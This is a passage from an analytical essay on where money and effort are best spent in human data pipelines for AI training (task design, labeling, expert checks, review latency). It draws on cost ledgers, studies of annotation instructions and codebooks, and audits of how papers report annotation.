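In the base-case ledger, an accepted item cost $71.25, and labeling made up 53% of that. Clearer instructions could save about as much as the more obvious fix, cheaper labels, if they cut the share of items that need an expert from 25% to 10% and raised the yield from 80% to 95%.

| Change | Calculation | Cost per accepted item |
|---|---|---|
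| None | $15 + ($30 + $15) / 0.80 | $71.25 |
| Labels at half price | $15 + ($15 + $15) / 0.80 | $52.50 |
| Clearer instructions, before their own cost | $15 + ($30 + $6) / 0.95 | $52.89 |
| Clearer instructions, with a $10,000 redesign | $20 + ($30 + $6) / 0.95 | $57.89 |
| Half-price labels and the redesign | $20 + ($15 + $6) / 0.95 | $42.11 |

Improving the design stage saves almost as much money as halving the price of labels, even though design is the smallest line in the budget and labels are the largest. Better design reduces the work at other stages. The team starts 2,105 items instead of 2,500 and sends about 210 to an expert instead of 625. At 50 expert decisions a day, that saves eight working days, minus the time the redesign takes, while halving the price of labels saves no time.

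Several assumptions drive this result:

- **The number of items.** The redesign pays for itself only above about 545 accepted items. In a project of 500, it would cost $20 per item and save $18.36.
- **The quality of the cheaper labels.** If they lower the yield from 80% to below 70%, the redesign is the cheaper option.
- **The size of the improvement.** If the redesign achieves only half of both improvements, the cost is $66.29, which is still below the base case.
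- **The value of an accepted item.** The ledger counts every accepted item as equally good. The rule about longer answers would also cut adjudication and raise the yield, and the ledger would record it as a success.

The ledger can therefore show which changes are affordable, but only a trained model can show whether they are improvements.

### Instructions against quality checks

The most direct published comparison of two stages comes from medical imaging. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to outline surgical instruments in frames from keyhole operations. They wrote three sets of instructions: 168 words of text, 446 words of text, and 961 words with pictures. Four annotation companies worked with each set, using different annotators each time. At each company, quality checkers then reviewed every outline and corrected it where they thought necessary.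 In all, the study collected 57,648 outlines from 924 annotators, including crowd workers, and 34 checkers.

When annotators had either of the longer sets of instructions, checkers at two companies did not change the typical overlap between the outlines and the reference answers, and checkers at the other two improved it by less than 2%. Annotators with the illustrated instructions did far better than those with the shortest instructions, even after checkers had corrected the work of the group with the shortest instructions. Checking helped most on difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments.

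Rädsch and colleagues conclude that buyers should improve their instructions before paying for checks. The evidence is strong within the study, but they did not spend equal amounts on the two stages, and they measured the outlines without training a model on them. The checkers also worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so any gaps in those instructions would have affected them too, and an outside expert might have caught more mistakes.

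### CHAI's experiments with critique quality

In CHAI, by contrast, checking made a large difference, and here Cen and colleagues did train models. To see how much the quality of the annotators' critiques mattered, they used language models to damage the critiques in three ways: making them inaccurate, removing a necessary correction, or keeping the complaint but removing the fix. In the third case, for example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

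The researchers then trained the same kind of model on each version. The caption score measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with a reference caption. Judging accuracy is how often the model scores a corrected caption above the faulty draft, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Caption score | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no critiques | 12.0 | 50.9% |
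| Inaccurate critiques | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Incomplete critiques | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Critiques without a fix | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Human critiques before the reviewers' check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Human critiques after the reviewers' check | **18.2** | **89.8%** |

Inaccurate critiques were no better than none. Having reviewers check the critiques raised judging accuracy by 16.7 points. It also raised the caption score by 3.4, compared with the 2.8 gained by adding unchecked critiques to captions alone.

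CHAI's pay rates allow a rough estimate of the gain per dollar. The training set covers about 3,000 videos, or 300 sets of ten, and reviewers earn $15 to $35 per set. Checking all of it would cost $4,500 to $10,500, or about $270 to $630 for each point of judging accuracy gained. This estimate leaves out the months of training that reviewers need. At $35 for a clean set, $4,500 could instead buy 43% more unchecked captions, but the experiment did not include a model trained on them, so it can't show whether the money is better spent on checking or on more captions.

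The gain from checking may also be somewhat inflated. The same reviewers checked the captions in the test set, so a model trained on checked data had an advantage in matching their habits. Each result is a single figure, so chance variation is unknown, though a difference of almost 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Real annotators may also make fewer or different errors than a language model told to damage a critique.

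Task design deserves some of the credit. CHAI's annotators have to use their critique to produce the corrected caption, so a complaint without a fix isn't enough. Two older projects asked only for criticism, and Cen and colleagues found that about half of the critiques in one and 90% in the other offered no fix. A reviewer could add the missing fixes one by one, but changing the task prevents the problem.

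### Three hours of expert time on a codebook

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tested several ways of spending expert time on the instructions themselves. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules, for labeling what tutors do in mathematics lessons. It had 29 kinds of tutoring move, plus "none". He, Zhou and colleagues had six language models apply the earliest version to 6,595 remarks by tutors, and treated strong disagreement between the models as a sign that the codebook was unclear.

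The experts then helped a model revise the early codebook in three ways: by editing the model's proposed changes, by answering its questions about unclear rules, or by labeling disputed remarks and explaining their choices. The same six language models applied each resulting codebook to 4,032 other remarks, and He and colleagues compared the labels with those the experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
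|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labeled 120 disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | **64.9%** |
| Written by experts over six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

Labeling with reasons gained about two points per hour of expert time, while editing gained at most 0.2. The model lacked the information to predict which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose, and asking them to approve its guesses did little to fix that.

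This complicates the equal-spending test. If He and colleagues had tried only the editing, they would have concluded that the instructions weren't holding accuracy back. A stage can appear unimportant because the team spent the money on it badly, so after a disappointing result the team should try a second method on that stage before moving on.

Comparing three hours with 300 greatly overstates the savings. The 300 hours also produced the test set labels and taught the experts the subject, and they drew on that knowledge when they explained their choices. The experts also tried the three methods in a fixed order and may have improved with practice. Labeling with reasons changed the entries for 24 labels, while editing covered 12. Covering more labels seems to help by itself, because the question method improved from 58.0% to 60.5% when the model could revise 25 labels instead of 12. The study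 covers one project with two experts, and nobody trained a model on the resulting labels.

### How the bottleneck moves

In the base case, the $10,000 redesign saves $18.36 per item and costs $5 per item. Suppose the team then spends another $10,000 on instructions, which cuts adjudication from 10% to 5% and raises the yield from 95% to 98%. This saves only $4.22 per item but again costs $5, so the team loses money. Halving the price of labels would now save $15.79 per item, so the bottleneck in cost has moved from the instructions to the labels.

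Additional labels also become less useful as the dataset grows. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, going from 703 to 1,405 labels took about three hours of work and added 3.8 points. Going from 7,025 to 14,049 took about 27 hours and added 0.8 points. An hour of labeling added nearly 50 times as many points in the first increase as in the second.

Expert checks follow a similar pattern. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labeled data, people checked the labels it flagged as doubtful, and new models were trained on the result. Their accuracy generally rose with the number of checks. If the model mislabels 15% of items, people would need to check only 15% of them with perfect targeting. Real targeting misses some errors, but adding a 10% buffer to that budget nearly closed the remaining gap in four of six datasets. More checks would then correct few additional errors.

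A bottleneck can also move because the models improve, even if nobody changes the human work. About 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are known to be faulty. When the best score was 33.2%, the best model failed 334 tasks, so those faults could explain at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which left about 95 failures, and the same faults could explain up to 86% of them. The true share is lower, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by remembering details of a later release. Even so, task design had become a much larger part of the problem.

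### The likely bottleneck in four kinds of work

For checkable tasks, the evidence suggests that task design is the bottleneck. Labeling costs almost nothing once a grader exists, and SWE-bench Verified still had faults after three experts reviewed each task.

For general chat preferences, the number of labels is probably not the main limit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unfiltered comparisons to a small starting set and saw almost no improvement in its reward model, while carefully selected comparisons improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining helps more when the interval is shorter, and they report a tenfold gain from fresh, well-chosen comparisons. Together, these findings suggest that review latency is the most likely bottleneck,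 but the evidence is weak because their annotators were simulated.

**Professional tasks judged by rubric** depend on experts who can define good work. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three small models using rubrics from several automatic methods, and its better rubrics produced the best results on all three. This comparison isolates the effect of the rubric but doesn't measure its cost. Model-written rubrics can use the wrong criteria. In one set of school science answers, *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) found that the human rubric based scores on the number of scientific questions a student asked, while the generated one based them on depth of understanding. Experts don't always write good instructions either. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case. *Rubricon*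 (2026) improved rubrics automatically without new annotation but describes them as still far from perfect.

On **contested value questions**, a team can't settle whose view should count by collecting more labels or using better experts. Extra labels help the team learn how opinion is divided, but the benefit shrinks quickly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how groups of annotators would label emotions in conversations. On each of three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved the prediction by less than half as much as the first. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer.

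| Kind of work | Likely binding stage | Main evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | Task design, especially graders | OpenAI traced 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks to faulty tests or descriptions | Repairing the graders and retraining brings less than spending the same sum on more tasks |
| General chat preferences | Review latency, with low confidence | Asghari and colleagues matched 200,000 old comparisons with under 20,000 fresh, well-chosen ones | With real annotators, a larger batch of older labels does as well for the same money and time |
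| Professional tasks judged by rubric | Task design, which takes scarce expert time | Better rubrics gave better models in *RubricArmor* | Model-written rubrics train models as well as expert ones, or checking each answer brings a larger gain |
| Contested value questions | Disagreement resolution | Trained psychiatrists judged by conflicting standards | Clearer rules and better facts remove most of the disagreement |

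## Whether research works on the stages that matter

If graders, rubrics and slow feedback hold training back, researchers who want better models should put much of their effort into improving them. It is hard to say whether they do, because the published audits record what papers disclose about their annotators, not which stage of the work the researchers were trying to improve.

### What a mismatch would look like

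Research is aimed at the wrong stage if one more project on a different stage would improve models more. Showing this requires a count of research projects on each stage, evidence about which stage is the bottleneck, and some reason to think research could improve that stage. The third is needed because a bottleneck can still be a poor research topic if the remedy differs on every project or is simply to hire more reviewers.

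Counting the papers on each stage is also hard, because a paper that studies one stage depends on all the others. Researchers who test a way to use fewer human labels, as the RLTHF project did, still need guidelines, which somebody else may have written years earlier. They may also run a pilot without mentioning it, and a company may run one every week and publish nothing. Most public evidence covers only what papers disclose about their methods, which is a poor guide to what researchers study and a worse one to what companies do.

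### The 2026 audit of annotation reporting

The largest audit of this kind is *Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the field's leading venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "manual annotation" and "crowdsourcing". The search found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained human annotation they could analyze. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories for each of the 2,667 annotation tasks it found.

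| What the paper discloses | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Annotators' level of expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| An agreement statistic | 40% |
| Guidelines that others can use | 34.1% |
| A specific rate of pay | 28% |
| A rule for settling disagreements | 24% |
| Training for annotators | 18.7% |

Papers usually report who did the work and how much they did, but much less about task design, training and what happened when annotators disagreed. They mention expert adjudication for only 56 tasks (2%), and 14 tasks kept the disagreement as a distribution of labels.

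The 86.5% for expertise includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini classed as needing no special knowledge. The 24% for disagreement rules is probably too low, because the audit counted simple averaging as having no rule and included tasks with one annotator per item, which have no disagreements to settle. The agreement figure includes 303 tasks in which people wrote free text, and Gemini was instructed to record no agreement statistic for these. Without them, the share with a statistic is 45%.

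To test Gemini, 12 people filled in the same form for 72 tasks in 41 papers, with at least two people on each paper, and then settled their differences. Gemini matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2% of the time. On whether a paper had released usable guidelines, these rates were only 71.9% and 66.2%. Such low agreement on a yes-or-no question makes the 34.1% a rough figure.

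The keyword search could also have distorted the results, since a paper that mentions annotators in its abstract probably describes them more fully. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked this with a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the gap averaged 5.2 percentage points and had no consistent direction, though a few gaps reached 16 or 18 points. They still warn that their rates may be too optimistic for the field as a whole.

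A better sample would not remove the main limitation, which is that researchers may not report all the work they do. They may leave out a pilot because they consider it routine or have run out of space. This also makes changes over time ambiguous. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, and the share that mention training rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. The share with disagreement rules hardly changed, going from 22.6% to 24.4%. The increases may mean that projects became more careful or that their appendices became longer.

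The audit is also only indirectly about model training. More of its tasks evaluated models' outputs (1,423) than created datasets (1,102), and many of those datasets are benchmarks.

### What dataset builders do with research

An earlier audit, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), covered only papers that introduce text datasets. It examined 591 papers, 298 of which had people label or write text. Of those 298, 52% gave an agreement statistic, 22% mentioned a pilot, and 18% estimated the share of wrong labels. The share that mentioned training annotators was also 18%, almost the same as in the later audit. For 46% of the datasets with labels, the paper did not make clear how the team settled disagreements. One person coded all the papers, and the sample favored popular datasets from top venues, so Klie and colleagues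 think their results are probably too favorable.

Researchers have long studied ways to estimate each annotator's reliability and weight the votes accordingly, but dataset builders rarely use them. Some researchers have found that weighting gives better labels than a majority vote. Yet in the earlier audit, 34% of the labeled datasets used a majority vote, and only two used Dawid-Skene, a classic weighting method. The 2026 audit found weighted votes in just five of its 2,667 tasks. The gain may be too small to justify the effort, since one team in the earlier audit tried such a method and got better results from a majority vote. Either way, the number of papers on a stage can be a poor measure of how much they improve it.

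Klie and colleagues also note that few studies have carefully measured how much the recommended practices improve quality or save time. This is closer to direct evidence of a research gap. A team with $10,000 to spend can find plenty of advice to run a pilot and train its annotators, but little evidence about which would help more.

Research on instructions had a similar gap. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no public research had examined how the choice of instructions for annotators affects RLHF. Outside RLHF, Rädsch and colleagues have compared short and long instructions for annotating medical images, and He and colleagues have tested ways to revise a codebook, but neither team trained a model on the resulting labels. Casper and colleagues list 23 problems, ten of which concern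 human feedback, but none is about how long feedback takes to arrive. The closest is how often to collect fresh labels during training.

People who build datasets describe other difficulties. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, interviewed 19 machine-learning practitioners, who said they constantly revised their data, had to check it by hand and struggled to get different workers to label it consistently. Cha and colleagues recommend better annotation tools, better task management and quicker communication between annotators and managers. Barber and Denain's interviewees also considered management the hard part. But the 19 practitioners came largely through the researchers' own contacts and were describing ordinary supervised learning, so their accounts are weak evidence about current laboratories.

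### The claim about missing agreement statistics

Jafari and colleagues, who studied the three psychiatrists, write that most major papers on RLHF leave agreement statistics out of their methodology sections, and they attribute this finding to the review by Casper and colleagues. That review doesn't seem to contain such a count. It cites three major papers that report agreement rates between 63 and 77%, and recommends that companies disclose how consistent their annotators are. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a 2023 review of 50 papers on steering language models with human feedback, names four that found low agreement, including the same three. The claim may still be true, but it isn't an established result.

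Outside researchers can also measure agreement in open datasets that include every annotator's judgment, even if the datasets' makers never did. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The more serious gap is probably in recent commercial models. For example, the short passage on human-made data in OpenAI's public summary for GPT-5.2 doesn't mention agreement.

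### Why outsiders can't trace a model's errors

Lambert observes that no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. HelpSteer shows that preference data alone can be public.

Contracts are one reason little human data is public. The default terms often prohibit a buyer from releasing the data, so a laboratory that wants to publish it would have to negotiate for the right. Cost is another reason, since many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human data.

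Lambert points out that without a complete record, outsiders can't check whether a model's behavior matches what the instructions to its annotators were meant to produce. They also can't trace its errors to a particular stage, because doing so requires the guideline, the individual judgments and the adjudication decisions.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) provides a little evidence on how an organization might divide this work internally. It compares highly educated in-house annotators, who had gone through several rounds of training, with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4's verdicts matched the in-house group's 64% of the time and the outside group's 44% of the time. Without an answer key, the comparison can't show whether training made the in-house group more accurate or its members just shared more of GPT-4's preferences.

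### Why cheaper labels may be a sensible target

Labeling is the largest cost in many projects. In the invented project with 2,000 accepted items, it made up 53% of the bill, and halving the price of labels saved $18.75 per accepted item, twice as much as halving the price of expert checks would have.

Labeling methods are also easy to reuse. A better way to choose which items people should label could help hundreds of teams, while a rule about ibuprofen warnings helps one. Researchers may reasonably work on the general problem and leave each team to write its own rules. They are also badly placed to study review latency, because most have no large training run waiting for labels.

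Vendors have good reason to work on design and review. Laboratories pay for quality, so a vendor that finds a better way to catch mistakes can win contracts with it. Publishing the method would help its competitors, so a lack of papers on quality control could mean that companies are working on it privately.

### What cheaper labels leave untouched

If labels were free, the invented project would still pay $33.75 of its original $71.25 per item for guidelines, training and expert checks. Free labels also wouldn't supply a missing rule, so the same items would still be wrong. Halving the cost of labels saves $18.75 per item and leaves labels at 36% of the total, so halving it again saves only $9.38. If models can now do much of the labeling for a few dollars, as they did for the TikTok comments, research on making labels cheaper has less to offer than it once did.

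Design work also doesn't always have to start from scratch. For example, other teams could take He and colleagues' method for finding unclear rules and try it on medical guidelines. A good procedure for testing graders could be just as reusable.

Private work does not seem to have solved the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees still found quality control difficult in early 2026. Lambert writes that some vendors delivered the data they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model. Some of that waste may be a normal cost of experimenting, but a vendor with a reliable process should deliver what it promised without being threatened.

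Outsiders also can't compare private solutions. A buyer could send the same 200 items to two vendors, with known answers hidden among them, but other buyers would learn nothing unless that buyer published the results. Secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally trained on written reasoning, and other laboratories can check whether they have done the same only because those cases became public.

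The strongest argument that research is poorly matched to the stages that matter is that researchers have tested many ways to produce labels but have rarely measured what the other stages cost or how much each improves a trained model. It is unknown whether they also write too few papers about those stages.

### A count that would settle more

A small team could find out much more with a study like this:

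1. **Sample recent papers at random.** The sample should cover preprints and company reports as well as conferences. A search for words like "annotator" would miss much of the work on unit tests and training environments.
2. **Code the stage each paper tries to improve.** Some papers will need two stages, and many will need none.
3. **Record what each paper measures.** This includes money, working hours and waiting time, and whether anyone trained a model on the result.
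4. **Check the coding.** Two people independently code 100 papers and settle their differences. A model codes the rest only if it does about as well as they do.
5. **Collect ledgers from real projects.** Each should give the cost, yield and delay at every stage, and the result of any test that spent the same sum on different stages. Companies could submit these in confidence to an independent group that publishes only combined figures.

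Five recent papers show what the coding might look like.

| Paper | Main stage | Cost measured | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | Labeling | Money | Accuracy of trained classifiers |
| Lee and Kim | Expert adjudication | Money and weeks | Accuracy of trained classifiers |
| Ban and colleagues | Expert adjudication | Money and seconds | Accuracy of labels |
| He and colleagues | Task design | Expert hours | Accuracy of labels |
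| Asghari and colleagues | Review latency | Number of comparisons | Quality of a trained language model |

Even these papers, which measure costs unusually well, are hard to compare because their tasks and measures of success differ. We can't tell from them whether an hour spent on a codebook is worth more than an hour of adjudication.

The count would be inexpensive. In their 2026 audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time coding 41 papers by hand, or €154 per paper, and €8,300 on having Gemini process 1,995 candidates, or about €4 each. In their random sample, 36% of papers contained human annotation, so a team would have to screen about 1,100 papers to find 400 relevant ones. Screening those with Gemini and coding 100 papers by hand would cost about €20,000. With a sample of 400, the estimate for a stage with a true share of 10% would usually fall between 7 and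 13%.

Suppose 60% of the papers counted were about labeling and 10% were about task design. If labeling also made up 60% of the cost in the ledgers, research effort would match spending, though that still might not be the best use of effort. If design gave the larger gain on most projects in the tests that spent equal sums, that would be evidence of a mismatch, and researchers should probably move toward design. If labeling gave the larger gain, or if several different ways of spending money on design achieved little, the current emphasis would look sensible.

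The ledgers would be the hardest part to get. Without them, the study would show which stages published research works on, but not whether it should work on different ones.
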